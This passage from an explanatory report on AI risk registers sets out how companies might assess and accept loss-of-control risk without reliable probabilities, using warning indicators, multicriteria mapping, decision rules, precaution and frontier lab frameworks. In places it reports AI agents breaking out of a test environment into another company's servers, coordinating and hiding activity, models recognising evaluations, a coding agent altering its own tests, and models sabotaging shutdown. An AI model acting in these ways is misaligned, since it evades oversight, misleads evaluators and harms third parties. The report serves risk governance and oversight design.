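OpenAI noticed suspicious activity from the July 2026 break-in six days after it had ended, which supports the objection that warnings may come too late. A sign is useful only if staff can detect it and act before the harm is done. Staff should therefore watch for early steps in a scenario, such as an unexpected network connection, and let software pause the agent without waiting for a meeting. These signs also don't depend on the model revealing its reasoning honestly.

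Early signs produce more false alarms. Suppose automatic pauses interrupt harmless work 20 times a year at €5,000 each, or €100,000 a year. If loss of control would cost €1 billion, the pauses are worth having when they reduce its yearly probability by more than 0.01 percentage points. They could easily do so if that probability is near 3.1%, but not if it is 0.001%. Casper and Mindermann call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence can lead people to neglect a risk. With an indicator, a company can at least take a cheap, reversible precaution first and keep the expensive ones for stronger evidence.

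### Mapping a disagreement

An indicator cannot settle what counts as harm. For ambiguity, Stirling recommends multicriteria mapping, an interview method that records how people rank their options and which values and assumptions produce each ranking. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, divide the interview into four steps:

1. The participant reviews the options and can add others (10 to 20 minutes).
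2. The participant chooses criteria for judging them (10 to 20 minutes).
3. The participant scores every option on every criterion (60 to 90 minutes).
4. The participant gives each criterion a weight according to its importance (10 to 20 minutes).

In the third step, according to the STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes*, the participant gives a pessimistic and an optimistic score, and the interviewer records the conditions behind each. Multiplying the scores by the weights and adding the results gives every option a low and a high total.

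In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) used the method to study a genetically modified crop. They argued that official assessments ignored many possible effects and routinely left out important cultural and social aspects of risk. Their participants included leading science advisers. The options for such a crop might include growing it freely, growing it with labels and monitoring, and farming organically instead. Two advisers who agree on every fact could still give opposite advice if one asks whether the crop is safe and the other asks whether it is better than organic farming. Mayer and Stirling (2004) later argued in *GM crops* that experts alone should not decide which questions to ask or which comparisons to make.

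The same steps would work for the coding agent with access to rented servers. In this invented example, the head of safety and the product manager give identical scores out of 100:

| Option | Ease of regaining control | Usefulness to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep server access | 10 to 60 | 80 to 90 |
| Require approval for each new server | 50 to 80 | 60 to 70 |
| Remove server access | 85 to 95 | 20 to 30 |

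The head of safety gives control 80% of the weight, and the product manager gives it 30%. Their totals are:

| Option | Head of safety | Product manager |
|---|---|---|
| Keep server access | 24 to 66 | 59 to 81 |
| Require approval for each new server | 52 to 78 | 57 to 73 |
| Remove server access | 72 to 82 | 40 to 50 |

Uncertainty determines the width of each range, and ambiguity causes the difference between the columns. *Unpacking sustainabilities in diverse transition contexts*, which applied the method to solar power and urban transport in India and Thailand, makes the same distinction between uncertainties within a perspective and ambiguities between perspectives. The two managers disagree only about weights, so further tests of the agent would narrow the ranges but might never lead the managers to the same choice. Requiring approval is a possible compromise, because on the map it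 comes second for both managers at the low and the high ends.

### Recording dissent

A committee can record disagreement with less work by publishing its members' different recommendations and reasons beside its decision, as the Bank of England's rate-setting committee does. Stirling notes that the Bank's committee takes care to hear about real-world conditions as well as formal analysis. A review committee could set out its members' different views on loss of control in a few paragraphs.

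Recorded dissent is more informative when people share an objective, as central bankers do. The government gives them an inflation target, and they choose an interest rate to meet it, so they disagree mostly about how the economy will behave, which is uncertainty in Stirling's sense. But if the minutes record that the product manager opposed removing server access, a reader cannot tell whether the manager expected fewer accidents than colleagues did or cared more about sales. Minutes also record dissent only from committee members, who rarely include the owners of servers that an agent might break into.

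A company can begin by asking each person who recorded a dissent what evidence would change their mind. If they name a test, somebody should run it. If no result would change their mind, the dispute is probably about values or definitions, and a mapping exercise is worth the extra time.

### Who should take part

The risk scholars Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn proposed that the circle of participants should widen as a problem moves from simple to ambiguous. Li, Taeihagh and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, a review that Klinke co-wrote, describe the four types of problem and the strategies that Renn and Terje Aven later gave for them:

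| Problem | Strategy | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: people know the causes and agree on the consequences | Apply routine procedures | Responsible staff |
| Complex: cause and effect are hard to connect | Gather more knowledge | Outside experts |
| Uncertain: nobody can establish the probability and consequences beforehand | Take precautions and prepare | Groups directly affected |
| Ambiguous: people interpret the harm differently | Discuss the differences in values | The wider public |

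Each row adds participants to those above it. Klinke and Renn's types don't exactly match Stirling's states, since he has no separate category for complexity and they have none for ignorance. Staff could review the filter's miss rate by themselves. For loss of control, the developer would also consult outside researchers and the companies whose servers its agents could reach. An even wider group would consider whether an hour without access counts as losing control.

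The rule has a weakness when a company applies it to itself, because whoever classifies the problem also decides who is consulted. An owner who classifies loss of control as "complex" only has to consult experts. People outside the company should therefore be able to challenge the classification, and someone other than the owner should answer them.

Wider participation takes time. An interview that follows the manual lasts 110 to 190 minutes, including introductions and closing remarks, so 12 interviews would take 22 to 38 hours before analysis. That is far too long during a break-in, but not for a yearly review of the few entries where values are in dispute, during which the developer can keep its existing restrictions in place. Leaving people out can also cause delays later. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts how controversies over chemical and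 physical risks exposed weaknesses in expert assessment. The US National Research Council then recommended that assessments also cover harms to people's economic well-being and to social, cultural and ethical values.

Capture is a more serious danger. A company could recruit participants who already agree with it, or a well-funded lobby could fill the places. Unilever funded the GM crop study, and Stirling recalls that the company's backing helped to attract the government's attention. Such funding can give a study influence, but readers are entitled to ask how the researchers chose the participants. Mapping offers some protection because it displays each view separately, so ten people who agree do not outvote one who doesn't. But the manual also lets analysts group participants into perspectives and combine their scores, which could hide a dissenting view in an average. Publishing each person's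 scores anonymously would let outsiders check the grouping. Managers who want to launch the product could also capture a review done by staff alone.

### When a judgement changes state

None of these methods includes rules for moving a register entry between Stirling's states. The rules below are inferred from the methods and apply to single judgements, not whole entries.

| Change | Evidence required | Who decides |
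|---|---|---|
| Ignorance to uncertainty | Someone can describe a harm and how it might happen | Anyone may propose it, and the owner must open an entry |
| Uncertainty to risk | Repeated counts in realistic conditions, and a forecast that later results confirm | A reviewer independent of the owner |
| Risk to uncertainty | A changed system, or a reason to think that tests no longer resemble real use | Anyone may trigger it, and the reviewer confirms it |
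| Any state to ambiguity | A definition or value that would change the assessment | Anyone affected may trigger it |
| Ambiguity to another state | The parties accept one definition | The parties, with a record of anyone who still objects |

Moving a judgement from uncertainty to risk means claiming to know a probability. This needs more evidence than the reverse move, because other people may relax their precautions in response. Any existing limit stays in force when a judgement moves from risk to uncertainty, because risk owners should not gain from choosing the move that needs less evidence.

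An executive can choose one definition for the register without the parties' agreement, but this doesn't move the judgement out of ambiguity.

Dutch biotechnology regulation already separates these roles. According to *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies*, policymakers and regulators set the standards, a separate group of assessors checks whether each application meets them, and researchers who want to run an experiment submit the risk assessment. An AI company could have its board set the standard of evidence, a reviewer apply it and the risk owner supply the results. Dutch regulators and assessors generally don't run experiments, so they depend on what applicants give them. A reviewer without direct access to the AI model would depend on the risk owner in the same way, which is one reason Casper and Mindermann want secure ways for outsiders to run their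 own tests.

### When learning makes a number less reliable

New evidence sometimes moves an entry away from risk in the narrow sense rather than towards it. Casper and Mindermann report that some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, examined one of Anthropic's Claude models, it found so many signs of this awareness that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

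Suppose the developer of the coding agent makes the same discovery. The agent altered the tests of its own work in 6 of 400 tasks, a rate of 1.5%. If it recognised 300 of those tasks as evaluations and behaved well in all of them, it cheated in 6 of the other 100, or 6%. The original count is still correct, but it is no longer a reliable measure of how often the agent would cheat in real work. The judgement should move from risk to uncertainty until the developer has evaluations that the agent cannot recognise. The 1.5% rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when they were unaware of being evaluated.

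The filter could move in the same direction. Casper and Mindermann mention a competition that found more than 60,000 ways round the safeguards of 19 AI systems. If one of these methods worked against the filter, the 0.2% miss rate would still apply to known requests but would be a poor guide to next month's. A review that only repeated the original 10,000 tests would miss the problem.

### The loss-of-control entry before and after July 2026

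The July incidents would have changed some fields of a loss-of-control entry and left others alone. Suppose another developer, whose agents work in a similar test environment, wrote its entry in June and reviewed it once OpenAI had published its technical report in August:

| Field | June | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| System and permissions | Test environment cannot reach the internet | Isolation is an assumption to test, not a fact |
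| Chance that a shutdown order fails for a day | 0.001% to 3.1% a year | Unchanged |
| Chance that agents enter another company's systems | Not assessed | Assessed separately, over a wide range |
| Main assumption | Monitoring detects a single resisting agent | Monitoring also detects agents that cooperate |
| Indicator | Unauthorised account | Also messages between agents that should work separately |
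| Last search | Scenarios with one agent | New search covering groups of agents |
| Rival definitions | Failed shutdown, or action outside permissions | Unchanged |

The shutdown range stays the same because the published accounts describe agents that nobody noticed for days rather than ones that defied an order to stop. The chance of a break-in needs its own line because people now have a real case to reason from.

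One case is still very little evidence. If ten developers had each run such tests for a year and one had suffered a break-in, the true rate for each developer could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400 years to one in two years. The count would also depend on what is defined as a break-in. The incidents therefore moved break-ins by agents from a possibility many developers had not assessed to an uncertainty, but there is still far too little evidence to treat them as a risk in the narrow sense.

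The ambiguity remains almost unchanged. The entry's two definitions now give conflicting answers about a real event, and people disagree about whether the agents' goal was misaligned. The event's level on the warning scale is also unclear. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But they also showed features of level 4. They gained access without permission, coordinated with one another and explored ways to conceal their activity, which arguably covers three indicators, and they did measurable harm to another company.

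### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Casper and Mindermann's agenda came out of a May 2026 meeting, two months before the break-in, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes the assessment of loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". To make the assessment more concrete, it recommends tracking a model's ability to undermine control separately from how often and why it does so. The relevant abilities include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. An agent that can copy itself but never tries needs different safeguards from one that keeps trying and fails.

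It also recommends measuring early components of a loss of control, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, under stated conditions. Evaluation reports should give the system's version, its environment, the task, the method used to draw out its abilities, the success criteria and the assumptions linking the test to the risk. Casper and Mindermann caution that such tests provide evidence about particular abilities but not about whether current systems could cause a full loss of control.

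Finally, the agenda calls for red lines that are clear enough to apply. A red line is like an indicator with a response fixed in advance, and the July incidents suggest how precise it would have to be. OpenAI and its critics would have argued about whether anybody had crossed a line such as "No loss of control during testing", but "No connection from the test environment to an outside computer" would have been broken as soon as the first agent reached the internet, whatever anyone thought the agents wanted.

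## How to accept or reject an entry without a reliable probability

Staff can use a red line such as "No connection from the test environment to an outside computer" to decide when to stop a test, but not whether to release a coding agent to customers. A company needs an acceptance criterion for that decision, which is a rule for judging whether it can tolerate the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place.

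The usual criterion is a limit on residual risk. The company sets the limit, estimates the risk and goes ahead if the estimate is below the limit. If the estimate is higher, it adds safeguards and estimates again. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this limit a risk threshold and collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

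Between those two nuclear limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This keeps operators reducing risks that already meet the upper limit, though critics call ALARP vague and say it stifles innovation.

A limit works well for the content filter. If the company tolerates a miss rate of up to 0.5% on known requests, a reviewer can accept the entry because the filter's whole plausible range (0.12% to 0.31%) is below that limit.

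The loss-of-control entry has a range of 0.001% to 3.1% a year. If the company borrowed the nuclear limits of 0.01% and 0.0001%, the top of the range would be 310 times the upper limit, and the bottom would fall between the two limits. Even the lowest figure would be too high to be broadly acceptable, so the company should look for more safeguards whichever figure is right. But it couldn't use the limits to decide whether to release the agent, because the range extends both above and below the upper limit. It would also need limits of its own, because the nuclear ones concern a person's death, which is a different harm from an agent ignoring a shutdown order for a day.

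### Where to set the limit

Other industries do not share a single limit that an AI risk register could copy. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident must be a hundred times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. The limit is once in 100,000 years for 10 deaths, once in 10 million years for 100 deaths, and once in a billion years for 1,000 deaths.

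How strict a limit is also depends on how much it covers. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million during a launch for each of three dangers, debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the old total of 90 in a million. If an AI company divided loss of control into ten entries and applied the limit for the original entry to each, it could accept up to ten times as much risk as before without noticing.

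Companies also have a reason to set the limit too high, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators should ideally set the limit.

### Whether a threshold should decide

Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for managers to see an estimate first and then declare it acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues put the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anybody analyses the risk. Using the same limit for different risks also helps a company decide how to divide its safety budget between, for example, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lets it choose the cheapest safeguards that work.

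A fixed limit gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate. If the limit is 0.1% and estimates range from 0.001% to 3.1%, an assessor who wants approval only has to argue for the lower end. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking a different person to estimate the probability of each step towards the harm. Someone who estimates only the chance that monitoring misses a copy of the agent would find it hard to steer the overall estimate.

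The lack of reliable estimates is a bigger problem, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. Koessler and colleagues would also use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. They would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of how much harm will follow.

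For loss of control, this indirect route solves only part of the problem. To calculate how good an agent must be at copying itself before the risk exceeds 0.1%, the company needs the same probability it lacked. But it can use judgement to set a rule that any agent able to copy itself to another machine needs extra safeguards before it gets access to rented servers. Testers can then check whether the agent has that ability. The rule will sometimes be too strict, because it doesn't account for how likely the harm is.

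*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) ranks the methods differently, preferring probabilities where possible, then scenarios, and capabilities alone only where neither works. Probabilities suit cybercrime because companies already report incidents, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. The severity of loss of control seems hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may never fit a numerical scale.

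In their scenario method, the full scenario is the top tier and partial versions of it are lower tiers. For the coding agent, the lowest tier might be an unauthorised account, the next a copy that staff delete within a day, and the highest a copy that nobody can remove. These tiers are closer to actual harm than a test score. But a company that waits for partial harm before tightening its safeguards is relying on a smaller failure happening before the full one. A capability test can give earlier warning, so the company has good reason to use both the test and the tiers.

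### Three rules applied to one decision

A company whose range extends to both sides of its limit still has to choose. Decision theorists have proposed rules that require no probabilities, and an invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company can release its coding agent to everybody, release it with restrictions or delay it. The agent may turn out to be benign, to cause moderate harm or to cause severe harm. The table gives the results in millions of euros:

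| Option | Benign case | Moderate case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −50 | −200 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 10 | −40 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an assessor guesses that the three cases have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The expected value of full release is 0.9 × 100 − 0.09 × 50 − 0.01 × 200 = 83.5, compared with 54.5 for restricted release and 0 for delay. A company that maximises expected value therefore chooses full release.

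Under maximin, the company ignores the probabilities and chooses the option whose worst result is best. The worst results are −200, −40 and 0, so the company delays.

Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If the agent proves benign, full release would have been best, so restricted release has a regret of 40 and delay a regret of 100. In the moderate case, restricted release is best, and full release has a regret of 60. In the severe case, delay is best, and full release has a regret of 200. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

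| Option | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | **83.5** | −200 | 200 |
| Restricted release | 54.5 | −40 | **40** |
| Delay | 0 | **0** | 100 |

The three rules favour three different options, although everybody agrees on the facts in the first table. Suppose severe harm would instead mean a loss of 1,000 under full release and 300 under restricted release. Expected value still favours full release, by 75.5 to 51.9. But the largest regret is now 1,000 for full release, 300 for restricted release and 100 for delay, so minimax regret favours delay, as maximin does.

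The larger losses might simply include other people's losses. The company might lose 200 itself, while the owners of damaged servers lose another 800. A dispute over whether the owners' losses belong in the table is a case of ambiguity, and no rule for handling unknown probabilities can resolve it. But the company can apply the rules to the table with and without the owners' losses. Minimax regret and maximin reject full release in both cases, so a company that accepts either rule can rule out full release before it settles the dispute.

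### What is wrong with each rule

Comparing options by expected value requires a probability, but a rough one can be enough. If the benign case stays ten times as likely as the moderate case, full release has the highest expected value until the probability of severe harm reaches about 16% with the smaller losses, or 4.2% with the larger ones. If severe harm means the loss of control in the register, even the top of the entry's range (3.1%) is below both figures. A company that cares only about the average result can therefore choose full release without a more precise probability.

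Few companies should care only about the average, though. A loss of €1 billion might bankrupt the company, leaving it no later successes to make up for the failure. This is Knight's exception, a decision that puts a whole fortune at stake.

Maximin has the opposite fault of counting only the worst case, so delay would remain the maximin choice even if a benign agent earned €100 billion. The choice also depends on the assumption that delay costs nothing. Suppose that in the severe case a careless rival releases a similar agent first, and the damage costs the company 50 despite the delay. The maximin choice is then restricted release, which has a worst result of −40.

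Minimax regret gives more weight to missed benefits, but people can manipulate its result by changing the list of options. Suppose the product team adds a fourth option to the example with the smaller losses, which is to give every customer's agent unlimited access to servers. This would earn 300 in the benign case, but lose 3,000 in the moderate case and 20,000 in the severe case. All three rules reject this option, but adding it raises the best benign result to 300. The largest regret becomes 200 for full release, 240 for restricted release and 300 for delay, so minimax regret now selects full release because of an option that nobody would choose. A reviewer should therefore ask who drew up the list and remove any option that the company would never adopt.

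### Testing the options across the range

Robust decision making, a method that analysts at RAND developed for long-term policy, makes more use of a probability range. Analysts calculate the results of each option under many sets of assumptions and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best option under one set. They also identify the conditions in which each option fails, and then try to improve that option.

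Suppose the coding agent has opened an unauthorised account, which raised the invented range for loss of control to between 0.01% and 24%. With the larger losses, and the benign case still ten times as likely as the moderate one, the expected values are:

| Option | Severe harm at 0.01% | At 5% | At 24% | Furthest below the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 86 | 32 | −174 | 174 |
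| Restricted release | 55 | 38 | −30 | 31 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 |

Restricted release is at most about 31 below the best option for any probability in this range. Minimax regret chose delay because it allowed the probability of the severe case to be as high as 100%. A credible upper limit of 24% is weak evidence about the true probability, but it is enough to change the recommendation from delay to restricted release.

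The table also shows that restricted release loses money near the top of the range, so it needs improvement there. If engineers added an automatic cut-off that reduced its severe loss from 300 to 100, it would be worth about 18 even at 24% and would be better than delay throughout the range.

The method depends on which cases the analysts choose. A thousand variations on the same shutdown failure would make the analysis look thorough without testing the company's main assumption, that monitoring works on an agent that resists. If the upper limit of 24% is wrong, the recommendation may be wrong too.

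### Precaution

The precautionary principle is about what to do before knowing how likely a harm is. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weaker than the principle's reputation suggests, because it rules out just one reason for delay, doesn't require a ban, and covers only cost-effective measures.

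In *The Idea of Precaution*, Rippe and Willemsen (2018) find that legal versions of the precautionary principle share two conditions: people fear damage of a certain seriousness, and they have limited knowledge of its probability. French and Italian specialists use "precaution" only for this situation and "prevention" when the probability is known. In Stirling's terms, prevention applies to risk in the narrow sense and precaution to uncertainty.

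Rippe and Willemsen also place a heavy burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. People whose actions cause fear of serious environmental damage must show that the damage is extremely improbable or scientifically absurd. Rippe and Willemsen argue this for new biotechnologies in the environment and leave open whether it applies elsewhere.

For AI, such a burden of proof could be impossible to meet. To be 95% confident that an agent ignores fewer than 1 in 100,000 shutdown orders, a developer would need about 300,000 drills without a failure. Those drills would still provide little evidence about an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A regulator who demanded this proof for every agent would in effect ban them all, including agents that can do little harm.

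Their account also does not cover ignorance. They write that, on the everyday understanding of precaution, nobody has a duty to guard against harms that nobody has observed or thought possible. Stirling disagrees and recommends flexibility and reversibility because surprises happen. Both positions are reasonable if the duty is modest. A company can keep the ability to withdraw its agent even though it cannot design a safeguard against a specific harm that nobody has imagined.

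### What safety regulators do without a probability

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has had to apply precaution in practice, to chemicals and machines. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance much as Stirling does. Its remedies for ignorance are to consult widely and to invite early criticism of HSE's thinking.

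HSE invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary assessment. Good reason doesn't require proof, but it must be more than pure speculation. It can be a similarity to something already known to be dangerous or a sound theory of how the harm would happen.

Loss of control arguably passes this test, because agents acted outside their authorisation for days in the July 2026 break-in, and models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in experiments. A claim that the content filter might take over the company's servers would fail, because nobody has explained how software that can only block text would do that.

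Once HSE has invoked the precautionary principle, its assessors construct a credible scenario and regulate as if it were true. If they suspect that a chemical causes cancer, they can assume that exposure will cause cancer and impose very strict controls. A developer could similarly assume that its agent will resist shutdown and require the other safeguards to contain it, so nobody has to estimate the chance that it resists. HSE makes its measures stricter as uncertainty grows, particularly for irreversible harm, and considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk.

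HSE gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing, but it does not treat an absence of evidence as proof of safety. The same applies to the misaligned-goal entry. If testers spend a year looking for a hidden aim with several good methods and find none, the company can reasonably be a little less concerned, though it learns much less from a year without testing.

British limits on breathing in hazardous substances at work show how a regulator can set a limit without claiming that it is safe. When the guidance appeared, there were two kinds of limit. If experts could identify a level with minimal risk, they set an occupational exposure standard at that level. For many substances that cause cancer or asthma, they could not identify such a level, so they set a maximum exposure limit based on what good practice could achieve at a reasonable cost. Both limits gave a concentration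 in air, but only the first implied that exposure at the limit was safe. An AI register should also distinguish a limit that somebody has shown to be safe from one that is the best the company can currently manage.

According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, British regulators also use the categories "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" for risks that nobody can quantify. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the framework behind these categories. The UK government's *Short guidance note precautionary principle* requires departments that cite precaution to give robust and proportionate reasons.

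### Stricter methods instead of a failure rate

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades before AI developers. They would have to run a flight-control program for about 3 billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a billion hours. That would take roughly 340,000 years on one machine.

Aviation regulators therefore judge how engineers develop the software. The main standard, DO-178C, assigns software a level according to how bad its failure could be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, many of them checked by someone independent, while software whose failure would be minor must meet 26. The most critical software also needs tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The standard does not convert a level into a failure rate. IEC 61508, a general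 standard for safety-related electronics, likewise recommends stricter techniques as the required safety level rises.

Setting the strictness of safeguards by severity suits entries such as loss of control, because people may agree on severity and the method doesn't require an estimate of likelihood. A developer could require more isolation, independent review and monitoring for an agent that can reach outside servers than for one that schedules meetings.

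The aviation precedent applies less well to neural networks. Aviation engineers can trace each part of a program to a written requirement and find code that has no purpose, but nobody can do this for a neural network's billions of parameters. A developer may follow a demanding procedure and still not know what its model has learned, so the strictness has to come mainly from limits on what the model can access.

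### Safeguards for a capability that a developer cannot rule out

OpenAI's response to its Astra model resembles HSE's treatment of a suspected carcinogen. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. It then required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because of this evidence and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

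By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

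The example supports acting on a suspicion, but it is a fairly easy case. Testers can measure hacking skill, so the doubt lasted less than a month. Doubt about a hidden goal might last for years, and a temporary restriction could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

OpenAI's new monitoring system applies a similar rule to individual alerts. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

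OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. Frontier models train without access to the live internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the system so that staff can find its weaknesses. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This can work without a probability, but reviewers must largely decide for themselves what counts as sufficient.

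### Tracked and research categories

A missing measurement has the opposite effect in OpenAI's method for deciding which capabilities its framework covers. An earlier trial version of the framework had an explicit rule for residual risk, which allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. In April 2025, the company stopped distinguishing low from medium risk and focused on whether a capability reaches "high" or "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

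The 2025 version also introduced five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Those that meet the criteria can become Tracked Categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts others in Research Categories, which could cause severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five of these:

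- working independently over long periods
- deliberately performing badly in tests
- replicating and adapting without help
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological risks

The first four are among the abilities that matter most for loss of control. If one of them stays in the research group because nobody can measure it well, it isn't subject to the rules that apply to better-understood dangers. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticised the 2025 version because only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and because the company had not yet specified its response to critical capabilities.

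A research category would be safer if it came with provisional restrictions from the start, which OpenAI could relax once it had a good test. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a threshold nobody can measure will never trigger anything, and it said it was developing better tests for these categories. Its later safeguards, such as monitoring every internal use of a frontier model with tools, also protect against some of the same dangers, but they came after a break-in.

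In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring its new safeguards together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

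OpenAI has since proposed similar rules for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that every developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text but is a weak indicator of how dangerous the model is. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

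### Anthropic's verbal ratings and the EU's tiers

Anthropic has described a risk in words when it lacked a number. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it judged that there was a "very low", but not completely negligible, risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave its reasons, including evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it.

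The rating avoids the false precision of a figure such as 12.8%, and a reader can challenge the reasons for it. But "very low" is hard to apply as an acceptance rule, because such terms can cover very different probabilities. The IPCC calls anything up to 10% "very unlikely", while a nuclear regulator would consider 0.1% a year far too high. If "very low" is good enough for release, the company should say so in advance and state which finding would raise the rating to "low". Otherwise managers could choose the word after they have decided to release the model.

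The EU's code of practice is stricter about measurement. It asks developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be defined in terms of model capabilities, but developers may add estimates of risk or measures of a model's tendencies. If tiers don't suit a risk, a developer can use some other criterion, except for the four risks that the code names, one of which is loss of control. A developer who cannot measure loss of control therefore has to find something related that it can measure. Under OpenAI's five criteria, a capability could be left off the tracked list because it can't be measured.

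Developers must also leave a safety margin that allows for errors in their tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people may get round. For example, if a developer believes an agent becomes dangerous when it succeeds in 50% of replication tests, it might stop at 30%. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so two developers with the same results could make different decisions. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

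OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit this code and California's law, with the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Comparison with a baseline

A company that cannot estimate the total risk may still be able to say whether its model adds to it. The increase is called marginal risk. If criminals can already find an attack method with a search engine, a model that repeats the method may add little risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks. They advise expressing it in percentage points or deaths rather than as a proportion, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

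Whether a model passes depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous attack on a power network is 1%, and every developer tolerates an increase of 0.1 percentage points. If ten developers release models one after another, each model adds 0.1 points, and each developer includes the earlier models in its baseline, then all ten models pass even though the yearly chance has doubled to 2%.

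Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting models that rivals are expected to release, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. OpenAI's 2025 framework raises a similar worry because, according to AiNews, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

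This argument is much weaker for loss of control. A second uncontrolled agent can do further harm even if a rival has already lost control of one, because each can break into different servers. There is also no baseline from before AI, because a world without AI agents has no risk of losing control of them. A company can still compare two versions of its own agent, and the EU code does not require outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable earlier one. But this comparison shows that the new model is safe only if there is good evidence that the earlier one was.

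### Which rule suits which state

The following matches are inferred from what each rule requires, and they apply to single judgements.

| State of knowledge | Suitable rule | What the company should settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
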